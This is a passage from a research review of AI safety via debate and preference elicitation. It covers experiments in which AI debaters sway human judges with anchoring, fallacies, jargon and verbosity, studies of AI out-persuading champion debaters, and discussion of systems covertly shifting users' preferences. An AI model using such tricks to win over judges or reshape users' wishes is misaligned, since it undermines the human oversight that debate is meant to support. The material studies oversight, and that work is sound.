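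An experiment testing whether people are above the threshold can easily give an overly optimistic result. Human debaters may lie badly because they dislike lying or have had little practice, and then the honest side wins for a reason that would not apply to a trained AI system. Irving and Askell therefore want to know whether honesty still wins once the debaters are skilled at debate.

Judges can also go wrong when nobody is exploiting them. In one of the informal debates at OpenAI, two experts argued over whether two classes of computing problems, PP and BPP, are probably equal. Even the layperson who watched the whole debate believed the liar, because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater could not tell what the judge was thinking and never corrected the misunderstanding. In the next debate, about quantum computers, the experimenters let a judge ask questions throughout,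 and every judge identified the liar.

### Planted tricks in detective stories

Experimenters can plant tricks of argument in a debate to test whether they sway judges even when both sides speak. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using four detective stories whose culprits they knew. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had found most suspicious. Both debaters knew the whole story, but the judge knew only what they reported. Each debater spoke three times, to describe the scene, make an accusation and rebut the opponent, and neither was allowed to invent facts.

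Liu and colleagues produced one plain debate for each story, then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in a style aimed at a known bias. They used four styles, applied each to either the culprit's accuser or the innocent suspect's accuser, and wrote two versions of each combination. That made 16 manipulated debates and one plain debate per story, or 68 in all. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect, earning a 50-cent bonus if they were right.

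| Style | What the manipulated side did | Shift towards that side, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Rearranged where it used information the judge had already met | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding words that added nothing | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
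| Verbosity | Argued at greater length, with an extra reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

If a plain debate would have split the judges evenly, a shift of 8.6 points means the side using a trick wins about 59% of the time. Both accusers used the tricks equally often, so the shift favoured the side using a trick, whether or not that side was right. No single style had a statistically significant effect, but only about 80 people saw each one, too few to detect an effect of this size reliably. The experiment therefore cannot show which styles work or whether some work better than others.

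Liu and colleagues first showed each debate to six AI models acting as judges. They kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model switched towards the manipulated side and none switched away, and they regenerated the rest until they passed. The debates were therefore not a fair sample of manipulative arguments, and the 8.6 points measure the effect of tricks that had already worked on at least one AI judge. The figure is a poor guide to ordinary debates, but perhaps a better guide to training, which would also keep whatever worked.

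A more serious limitation is that the opponents never answered the tricks. To keep everything else constant, Liu and colleagues reused the other side's speeches word for word from the plain debate, so nobody told the judge that an argument was a fallacy or that a technical term meant nothing. The case for debate depends on opponents pointing out such flaws. The experiment shows that hearing the other side's case does not protect judges from a trick that the other side ignores, but not that debate fails when the opponent responds, so the title's claim that biases compromise debate goes further than this evidence.

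Some evidence suggests that exposing the manipulation would help. Judges answered questions about bias after giving their verdicts, and 30 per cent of those who judged manipulated debates correctly identified the manipulated side. Only 48 per cent of them had chosen that side, compared with 63 per cent of the others. But some judges may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

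Speaking order seemed to matter about as much as the tricks. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41 per cent when the innocent suspect's accuser did. On the scale used for the tricks, that is a shift of about 11 points towards whoever spoke first. But the order was fixed within each story, so this compares one pair of stories with another, and the culprits in one pair may have been easier to spot. Across both pairs, judges were right about 52 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. Judges who can barely tell who is right have little besides style to go on, so the tricks might have mattered less in easier cases. Among judges who explained their decisions, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time and the rest 46 per cent.

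Liu and colleagues told the debaters which tricks to use. They did not test whether a system trained to win debates would discover such tricks for itself.

### AI systems against champion debaters

Judge hacking might be a manageable risk if AI systems were no more persuasive than people, since courts and parliaments already deal with skilled human advocates. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the persuasiveness of AI systems and humans in nearly 19,000 text conversations with about 6,900 people. In most of these, a person rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, talked to an AI system or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

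The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did. The AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

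Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The AI system still won by 4.1 points. It normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. It lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the experimenters limited it to roughly human length and speed.

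The limits reduced the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. Counting only accurate claims lowered the figure to 75 per cent. People also seemed unable to tell when a persuader was unreliable, since the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether the person felt their partner had lied or made things up. In these respects, they were much like the judge sceptics imagine, who goes by the number of reasons.

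But nobody argued for the other side, so these conversations resemble consultancy more than debate. In a debate, two AI systems can write equally fast under the same word limit, so neither has the speed advantage that the AI system had over the champions. An opponent can also point out false claims that the judge has missed.

A judge who cannot recognise false claims must rely on the opponent to find them, and the opponent may not have enough words to refute them all. If a claim takes one sentence to make and three to refute, an opponent with the same word limit can refute at most a third of the claims, and only by saying nothing else. Debate theorists answer that one refutation should be enough, because a debater caught in a lie loses. That works if judges follow the rule, but if they instead count the unrefuted claims, a debater with 36 out of 37 left may seem to have a strong case. We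 cannot tell from Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations which of these human judges would do.

Persuasion experiments cannot show that people's answers got worse, because policy positions have no known correct answer. Someone who changes their mind after learning several relevant facts may have moved closer to a considered preference. Hackenburg and colleagues allow that AI persuasion could leave people better informed, though accuracy varied widely between models. But the choice of persuader made a large difference. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after discussing the same positions with a person, depending on the group of persuaders. The AI systems may have presented more of the positions' merits, but a developer who recorded the new opinions as what people wanted would still get different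 data depending on who had persuaded them.

In a separate experiment, AI systems were also better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who had talked to an AI system gave about 21 pence more on average, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

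### How hard the whole problem is

The tricks in Liu and colleagues' experiment came from published lists of human biases. A system much more capable than its judge might find weaknesses that nobody has identified, and designers could not write rules against those. How much this matters depends partly on how hard it is to align very capable systems by any method.

Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, disagree about that. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records their 90-minute debate at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. They began by taking turns stating beliefs that the other might reject, and the listener raised a hand higher to show stronger disagreement. Yudkowsky said that superalignment, the task of aligning AI systems far more capable than people, is probably beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving, now chief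 scientist at Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

Although Irving is relatively optimistic, he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the right time to slow down AI development was "now", and that a careful analysis would put it some way in the past. Yudkowsky's objection is about institutions, so a better protocol would not answer it by itself. Even if theorists proved that a form of debate resisted judge hacking, a company would still have to choose its judges well, check their work and stop training when the checks failed.

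### Allowing for a share of errors

In 2025 Irving proposed changing the game to tolerate some systematic error. He assumed that people answer at most a small share of questions wrongly, say 1 per cent, but that nobody knows which ones. In the revised game, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may mark up to 1 per cent of the questions the judge could face. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob replaces the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

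Suppose there are 10,000 possible questions, so that Bob can mark 100. If Alice's argument depends on a single judgement, he marks that one and wins. If it depends on a majority of 301 judgements and all of them support her, he can reverse 100, but she still wins by 201 to 100. If only 240 support her, he can reverse 100 of those, and she loses by 161 to 140.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive any errors in that share of the answers. Exploiting the judge's weakness for jargon doesn't help her if Bob can mark the questions where jargon misleads the judge and correct the answers. The drawback is that Alice can also lose when she is right, as she may have in the last case, where all 240 judgements might have been sound. Li and colleagues' rule against arguments that are too sensitive to small errors has a similar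 drawback.

Bob's list of marked questions would usually be too long to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob at the start and asking it whether it would mark each question as it comes up. The developers can test the copy on random questions to check that it does not mark too many.

It is harder to decide what the 1 per cent is a share of. People may answer 99 per cent of everyday questions correctly, but skilled debaters do not choose questions at random. Irving points out that they could steer nearly every debate towards the remaining 1 per cent, which would make the guarantee worthless. Measuring the share against a very large pool causes the opposite problem. If the pool contained a million questions, Bob could mark 10,000 of them, including all 301 that Alice needs, and she could not win however good her argument was.

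No one can directly measure how often people are wrong about questions that have no known answer. Developers could estimate this by giving a sample of questions to larger, more expert teams with more time, and checking how often ordinary judges disagree with them. They could also raise the allowance for human error until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. That would show how much error the system could guard against while still making progress, which may be less than the amount people make.

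### Adding more judges

Another reply is to use several judges. Irving and Askell list it among the ideas to test, and Voudouris and colleagues made a case for juries in 2026. The mathematics goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of eleven judges has a probability p of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{11-k}$$

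The sum adds the chances that exactly six, seven, and so on up to eleven judges are right. When each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. With 101 such judges, the figure rises to about 98 per cent.

If eleven independent judges are each right only 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 25 per cent of the time, and adding judges makes it worse. A jury is therefore another amplifier. Its majority is more accurate than a single judge when each judge is right more than 50 per cent of the time, and less accurate when each is right less than 50 per cent of the time. Judges in the detective experiment were right 41 per cent of the time when the innocent suspect's accuser spoke first. A majority of eleven independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 27 per cent of the time.

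Shared biases also break the assumption of independence. Suppose that a trick appears in three debates out of ten and works on most people. Each judge is right 75 per cent of the time without the trick and 25 per cent of the time with it, which still averages 60 per cent. But the trick pushes all eleven judges towards the same mistake. The majority is right about 97 per cent of the time without the trick and 3 per cent with it, or 69 per cent overall. Adding judges could not raise that above 70 per cent, because a larger jury is even more likely to be wrong in the three debates out of ten where the trick appears.

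Training could make this worse, because a debater that wins more often with the trick will learn to use it in more than three debates out of ten. If it used the trick in every debate, a single judge would be right a quarter of the time and a jury of eleven would almost always be wrong. Using a jury would remove the random errors, which a debater can't exploit, but not the errors that the trick causes.

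Juries help more if their members have different weaknesses, so that an argument aimed at one juror's prejudice puts another off. Liu and colleagues cite research that finds both benefits and vulnerabilities in judging by jury. Replacing the jurors with AI models would not guarantee different weaknesses, since AI judges, like human ones, tend to prefer longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. Developers could also look for better individual judges. Irving and Askell are encouraged by forecasting tournaments, in which some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals year after year, and brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts a year or two later. They hope to find or train "superjudges" in the same way, but warn that the selection method could introduce its own biases.

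## The view that preferences take shape while people are asked

People who are hopeful about debate and people who are worried about it both assume that a verdict can be better or worse. When the question is what someone wants, the obvious standard for judging the verdict is the preference that person already holds. But many psychologists think that people often have no existing preference on unfamiliar questions, and that they work out an answer when asked, with the form of the question affecting their answer. If so, a debate on such a question would partly produce the preference it records, as would an interview or a survey.

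### Two bets in a Las Vegas casino

*Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012) argues that people have basic values but must construct specific preferences from them. Someone may have cared about both health and independence for decades without ever deciding whether an AI assistant should comment on their drinking. The opposite assumption is that people have fairly definite opinions, which careful questioning brings out undistorted. *Knowing What You Want* (2011), a chapter on measuring changeable values, describes this assumption as "an article of faith" among students of choice. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff challenged it in "Is there anything in there?", the subtitle of his 1991 paper on asking people about their values.

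The best-known evidence comes from experiments that ask for the same preference in two ways. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviews them. In one, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people in a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

- **Safe bet:** 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, and 1 in 12 of losing 24.
- **Long shot:** 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, and 10 in 12 of losing 5.

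Both bets are worth nine chips on average. Participants first chose which bet they would rather play and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often. But of those who had chosen the safe bet, 87 per cent put a higher price on the long shot.

Slovic explains that people who set a price on a bet start from the amount they could win and do not adjust it enough for the odds, whereas people who choose between bets pay more attention to the odds. Because a price is a sum of money, setting one draws attention to the other sums in the problem. When researchers replaced some of the cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent. Both questions are fair, and the results do not show which one reveals the real preference.

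In another experiment, which bears more directly on debate, researchers described two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. Asked to choose, 67 per cent of people picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in a number that would make the two equally good. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent of them would have picked the programme that saved more lives. Slovic suggests that people who choose look for a reason they can defend, such as "it saves more lives". Debaters supply such reasons, so a debate might pull people even further towards whichever option is easier to justify. This is only a guess, because none of these experiments included a debate.

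### Ratings without opinions

Developers who train AI systems on people's ratings face the same difficulty. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where one person had rated the same thing more than once. In one dataset, a rater scored the chatbot reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another, a rater gave one wording of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor the maximum score for harmfulness and another wording zero.

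Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish people who have no opinion from people who construct one on the spot. The rater of the greeting probably had no opinion, since there was little to have one about. Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model, which could reasonably seem balanced on one day and evasive on another. Of 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 57 per cent to absent opinions and 32 per cent to constructed ones. This split is rough because they sorted the cases by their own reading of the content.

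A reward model learns only from raters' choices, not from the reasons for them. If a rater who weighs real merits differently each time makes the same choices as one who just picks whichever answer comes first, the model cannot distinguish them.

The inconsistencies also do not simply cancel out. The more consistent raters judged requests about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent ones did, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict for 18.6 per cent of the requests. Still, the evidence does not show that people make up all their answers. When raters saw two wordings of the same request, their two scores were within 15 points of each other 71 per cent of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and expect the most trouble on questions of value.

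### A system that helps to make its own target

A survey researcher who influences an answer usually does so once, but an AI system that talks to someone every day can influence their preferences, learn from the result, and adapt to the preferences it helped create. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that developers should therefore stop treating a person's preferences as a fixed target outside the system.

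Their argument starts from three claims about preferences. People have several layers of them, from passing urges through practical goals to lasting commitments and values, and the layers can conflict. Preferences also change over time, and people construct them partly through interaction, including being asked about them. Suppose a video app learns that someone enjoys short, exciting clips and shows that person more of them. After a few months, the person may have lost the patience for long films. The app's predictions would then be more accurate, and its users might report being satisfied, but partly because the app had changed what they prefer.

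Kanwal and Tran consider such influence unavoidable and do not want to ban it. They want designers to model how a person's preferences and beliefs would develop under different ways of interacting, and to rule out those that would change the person unacceptably. They list debate among the methods that refine an objective but then leave it fixed. This seems fair to the theory of debate, which treats human judgement as a black box that gives fixed answers or gives answers with fixed probabilities. On their account, a developer who trains on debate verdicts should also consider how months of reading debates would affect the judges.

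### Asking instead of arguing

If people construct preferences anyway, a questioner can help them do it carefully. Slovic quotes a proposal that designers of surveys about the environment should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". He also describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's warning that doctors who explain options to obtain informed consent help to construct the patient's preference, and should do so knowingly and take care not to dominate. This view favours methods in which a questioner helps a person reflect without trying to persuade them of an answer.

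Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built such a method with a language model as the interviewer. In their first study, 21 people watched simple characters pick apples on a grid divided into four orchards, each with its own owner. The participants had to teach the system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour from the blue character. The dialogue worked as follows:

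1. The system sorted recorded episodes into groups of similar ones and showed the participant a typical episode from each group.
2. The participant said whether the blue character was being respectful, and why.
3. The language model guessed which features the participant was relying on, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard. It also suggested features the participant had not mentioned.
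4. The participant accepted or rejected these suggestions. If their idea of respect had changed, they could go back and revise their comments.
5. The system then looked for the new episode it was least sure about and asked the participant to judge and explain that one too.

To measure how unsure it was, the system used the probabilities that the language model gave to the two labels:

$$U = 1 - |p_{\text{respectful}} - p_{\text{disrespectful}}|$$

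An episode with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an uncertainty of 0.2, while one with 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9 and is much more useful to ask about.

The whole conversation then became the reward model. To score a new episode, a language model read the conversation and a text version of the episode, then predicted whether that participant would call the episode respectful. Nobody had to convert the participant's reasons into numbers, and participants could define respect differently. That mattered because they used twelve features between them, and only one pair relied on exactly the same set.

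After the dialogue, participants labelled 50 episodes, 20 of which served as the test. Blair and colleagues ran a second study in which nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They compared the method with a language model that was given participants' comments on examples but no reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks trained on up to 30 labelled examples from each person.

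| What the model learned from | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Comments on examples, without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| 30 labels from the same person | 59% | 79% |
| 30 labels from every participant, pooled | 48% | 77% |

The reflective dialogue helped in both studies, but the second had nine people, so the size of the gain there is very uncertain. The dialogue did best in the orchard study, where people disagreed more about what they wanted. In the self-driving car study, where they agreed more, a simple network with enough labels did considerably better. The language model was GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so newer models might score higher throughout.

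Participants labelled the test episodes only after the dialogue, a weakness that matters a great deal for this view. Five of the 21 reconsidered their idea of respect because of features the system had suggested. Only the model that read the dialogue had seen those suggestions, so some of its nine-point gain over the comparison model may have come from predicting preferences that the system had helped to form. Blair and colleagues regard the changes as evidence that reflection is valuable, and they may be right. But without labels from before the dialogue, nobody can tell how far the system captured what participants already meant by respect and how far it changed their views.

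### Questions about what remains unclear

A more recent method, from *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026), goes further in choosing what to ask. It gives a language model examples of the requests the model will have to handle, along with the possible responses. The model asks about features that differ between the responses and on which the user has not yet expressed a view. If the options for a drink include iced tea and hot coffee, it asks about temperature. Once the user has said "Cold, always", it moves on to sweetness or caffeine. When it judges that it has enough information, it writes the user's preferences as a short numbered list of rules, which it or another AI model can apply.

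In a study with 30 people, decisions based on these rules were right 84 per cent of the time on familiar kinds of kitchen task. A method that asked questions but kept only the transcript was right 69.5 per cent of the time. On unfamiliar kinds of task, the two scored nearly the same, at 87 and 85 per cent. All but one participant agreed that the rules represented their preferences accurately.

A person can read a list like this and correct it, which is much harder with the numbers inside an ordinary reward model. In one published example, a user said to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, and the system wrote "Avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch". A user who eats at noon and wants coffee at one would notice the mistake. It is harder to notice how the questions influence the answers. The system asked the same user to choose between "healthier" and "indulgent" snacks, and few people on a diet will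 say they prefer the "indulgent" ones.

Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay stable while the system is in use, and they compared the methods using a fixed preference profile. Their accuracy figures therefore measure how well each method represents a preference, but not whether the questions changed it. Their system also rejects a new rule if it fits the user's recent decisions worse than the old one does. This guards against a single misleading answer, but it could also make the system slow to update when someone changes their mind.

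### A hiker who wants to go alone

Suppose a hiker plans to cross a mountain ridge alone in winter, which is dangerous but legal. A developer wants to know how the hiker would like an AI assistant to respond to plans like this.

In a debate, one debater might argue that the assistant should help plan the route, and the other that it should first try to talk the hiker out of going. The first says the hiker will go anyway and will be safer with a good route. The second replies that rescue helicopters cannot land on the ridge in high wind. The first answers that the assistant can mention this and still help. The hiker may not have known about the helicopters, and if the claim is false, the first debater has a reason to say so.

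But a possible death is easier to argue from than a wish to be left alone, so the debate might push the hiker towards more caution than they would want in an assistant they use every day. A clever opponent could push the other way by flattering the hiker's self-reliance. The debate also starts from two fixed answers, so if the hiker would prefer one clear warning followed by full help, neither debater may be arguing for it.

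An interviewer would start with several cases, such as the winter hike, a week-long fast and putting all one's savings into one company's shares. The hiker wants help with the hike but a warning about the shares. The interviewer suggests that the hiker worries more about money than about injury. The hiker disagrees, having hiked for twenty years and never bought a share. They settle on a principle: "Warn me about risks I have no experience of, and otherwise just help." The principle is more useful to a developer than a verdict on one trip, because it applies to plans nobody has mentioned yet.

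The interviewer has to make the hiker face a conflict between values. In *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, a survey of about 800 patients in family practices, patients gave a median rating of 10 out of 10 both to living as long as possible and to being comfortable and suffering as little as possible. A hiker asked to rate safety and freedom separately would probably rate both highly too, so the developer would learn very little.

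An interviewer's questions can also influence the answer. An interviewer who describes three hikers who died will probably hear a different principle from one who describes three apps that annoyed their users with repeated prompts. The hiker knows that a debater is trying to win, but may mistake an interviewer's suggestion for their own idea. And if the hiker wrongly believes that a helicopter can always reach the ridge, the interview may produce a neatly worded principle based on that mistake, because nobody has the job of challenging it.

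The interview is better for finding answers worth considering, while the debate is better for testing the beliefs behind them. A developer could start with the interview, then have one debater attack the hiker's draft principle and another defend it.

### What would make one method better

One method may still be better than another even if every method shapes the answer. Slovic argues that when the right choice is not apparent, the quality of a decision lies in how the person reached it. However, it is hard to say what a good process looks like.

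An obvious test is whether the person endorses the result on reflection. Kanwal and Tran include a version of this, asking whether someone looking back at the end would approve of how things had gone. But people can endorse preferences they never had. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), experimenters had 50 people choose between pairs of AI-written texts, then secretly swapped four of each person's choices. Of the 50 people, 39 noticed none of the swaps. Many went on to justify the text they had rejected. More thorough reflection might catch such errors, but the person reflecting would still be someone the system has influenced. If the video app has destroyed someone's patience for long films, that person may sincerely approve of the short clips.

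Stability is easier to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether answers stay the same across time, wording and order. Retesting people after a delay is one way to do this. A large swing between equivalent questions is good evidence that a developer should not rely on either answer. Stable answers are not necessarily reliable, though, because people can be consistent for bad reasons. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean comforting, and both would pass the test while answering different questions. The reversals between bets eventually disappeared in market experiments that used repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The participants may have discovered what they had wanted all along, or the penalties may have trained them to be consistent.

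The method should also avoid manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrasts persuasion through reasons that a person can consciously evaluate with manipulation, which often works covertly and exploits weaknesses in judgement. Debate does fairly well by this standard, since each side can expose the other's tricks. But giving reasons openly is not enough if somebody has selected them to serve the company that runs the system. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots, argues that detecting influence is not enough to identify manipulation, and that researchers must ask whether the influence serves the user's own goals. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes how a system that knows a user well could gradually shift their wishes in a profitable direction while appearing to serve them.

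Asking users whether they feel manipulated would not be enough to determine whether they are. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises the possibility that an AI system could change what its users count as manipulation, until they regard covert influence as legitimate persuasion.

Kanwal and Tran would also limit the amount of influence, whatever its kind. They compare a person's expected preferences at time t under the system's policy, π, with what they would be under some baseline policy, π₀:

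$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Here θ stands for the person's preferences and d for a measure of distance. Designers would cap both the change at each step and the total change. If 50 per cent of hikers want a warning when asked directly and 80 per cent want one after an interview, the interview has moved the group by 30 percentage points, which is more than a cap of 20 points would allow.

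The result depends heavily on the baseline, and a direct question is hardly a neutral baseline. A cap also limits good and bad changes equally. A debate that led an employer to stop rejecting applicants because of their names would count against the cap as much as one that made the employer more prejudiced. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention does not work when existing preferences involve discrimination or addiction. Requiring instead that a system be at least as good as doing nothing, by every preference the person might come to have, would often prevent it from acting.

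Their least controversial condition is that the system should not make the factual beliefs behind people's preferences less accurate. A developer can often check this without knowing what the person ought to want. In the hiker's case, the condition would count against an interview that left the mistake about helicopters in place and made the hiker more confident of it. It would not be enough to choose between two hikers who know all the facts about the ridge but want different things because different questions led them there.

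## Whether debate makes human judges more accurate

A debate should not make people's beliefs about the facts less accurate, however it affects their preferences. Experimenters can test this by counting how often judges choose correctly on questions with known answers. Two experiments with human judges in 2022 found no benefit from debate, while later ones found clear gains. Much of this difference is due to what the judges could see and what the experimenters compared debate with.

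### Debates about science-fiction stories

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid experienced writers to argue about stories of around 5,000 words. For each question, one writer defended the right answer and another defended a tempting wrong one. Each had 500 characters for the argument and could add up to three short quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose an answer and could consult the whole story. They were most accurate when they saw the quotations without the arguments and least accurate when they had only the story, so the writers helped by pointing to the right passages, but arguing about those passages added nothing.

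The writers had not replied to each other, so this was barely a debate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, gave judges five minutes with the story and let them abstain. After reading the counter-arguments, judges chose the right answer 72.2 per cent of the time and the wrong one 20.7 per cent, compared with 74.8 and 17.5 per cent when they had only the quotations. The small difference could easily be chance, but there was no sign of a benefit.

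Michael and colleagues then tested judges who could not read the story. Their 19 participants, twelve of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Software highlighted the debaters' quotations so that judges knew they were genuine. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was hiding it, whereas an opponent in a debate has every reason to quote that evidence.

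Michael and colleagues added consultancy several months after they began collecting debates, and the set of debaters changed in the meantime. This change could explain some of the ten-point gap, although the result held when they partly controlled for it. They found no such gap when GPT-4 argued instead of humans, with judges right after 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies. Judges were right more often when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer as a consultant (87 per cent) than when it defended the right one (74 per cent), perhaps because they could tell from its bad arguments that the answer was wrong.

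Within a few months, other researchers had AI debaters good enough to help judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and then pick the most persuasive. Human judges were right 60 per cent of the time with no help, 78 per cent after a consultancy and 88 per cent after a debate. People who can read the stories at leisure answer about 89 per cent of such questions correctly. Khan and colleagues had trained and screened their judges, keeping 21 of 30 recruits, so ordinary people might do less well.

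They also tested the sceptics' worry that persuasive debaters will mislead judges. An AI judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, because persuasion helped the honest side more than the dishonest side. With consultants, more persuasion made the judge less accurate. These results are encouraging for debate, but picking the best of 16 drafts searches for a judge's weaknesses much less thoroughly than training would.

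### Why the early results differ from the later ones

Longer debates do not seem to explain the difference. Arnesen and colleagues found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that AI judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates. Individual judges can still end a debate too soon. In a third of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind. There were only about two dozen wrong verdicts, but requiring one more round after any change of mind would be an easy precaution.

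Letting judges ask questions does not explain it either. Khan and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters after each round or only read a finished transcript. This was surprising because questions let judges direct the debaters to whatever they are unsure about, and questions had seemed to help in OpenAI's informal debate about quantum computers. Perhaps questions matter more when a judge is likely to misunderstand the subject, as with a technical problem, than when the subject is the plot of a story.

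The information gap is a better explanation. The judges in 2022 had the story and could search it themselves, so reading the arguments took time away from reading the story. Later judges could learn about the story only from the debaters and started out able to do little better than guess, so they had much more to gain from the debate.

Experiments with AI judges support this explanation. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy and with letting the judge answer alone on nine sets of questions. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine. Debate was clearly better than answering alone only when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. It helped a little or not at all on questions about mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the judge had the same material as the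 debaters. Judges who could read the article themselves did better than those who relied on debate.

The information gap makes debates easier to judge in these experiments than on many real questions. A debater who must quote from a fixed text cannot invent evidence. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, the dishonest debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer was correct, and the judge could not tell. Debates about hidden stories also do not test whether debate helps a judge who has all the facts but cannot work through them, like the person choosing a city's transit system.

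### Judges with views about COVID-19

Few people have strong beliefs about a science-fiction story they have never read. To test judges who did have prior beliefs, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Both groups judged whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical masks. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific papers.

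Each judge gave an answer and a confidence level, spent three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant, and then answered again. Judges could question the AIs during the rounds. GPT-4o played all the debaters and consultants, and could cite sources. The judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
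|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate made both mainstream judges and sceptics more accurate by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues stress that its advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, not statistically significant), but this is because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. A test of whether the two groups really responded differently was inconclusive.

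Consultancy did most harm when the consultant was wrong and the judge had started out right. In this position, only 39.5 per cent of mainstream judges kept their correct answer, compared with 60.9 per cent of sceptics. Sceptics may be better at resisting a lone consultant, but each figure rests on only about 70 sessions. Debate was safer for mainstream judges, who gave up a correct answer in 8.6 per cent of debates and 22.9 per cent of consultancies.

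Debate was less effective at correcting errors that judges felt sure of. Among judges who began with a wrong answer, 61.5 per cent of those with low confidence switched to the right one after a debate, compared with 33.3 per cent of those with high confidence. Consultancy corrected 41.9 per cent of the high-confidence errors, though the difference from debate could be due to chance.

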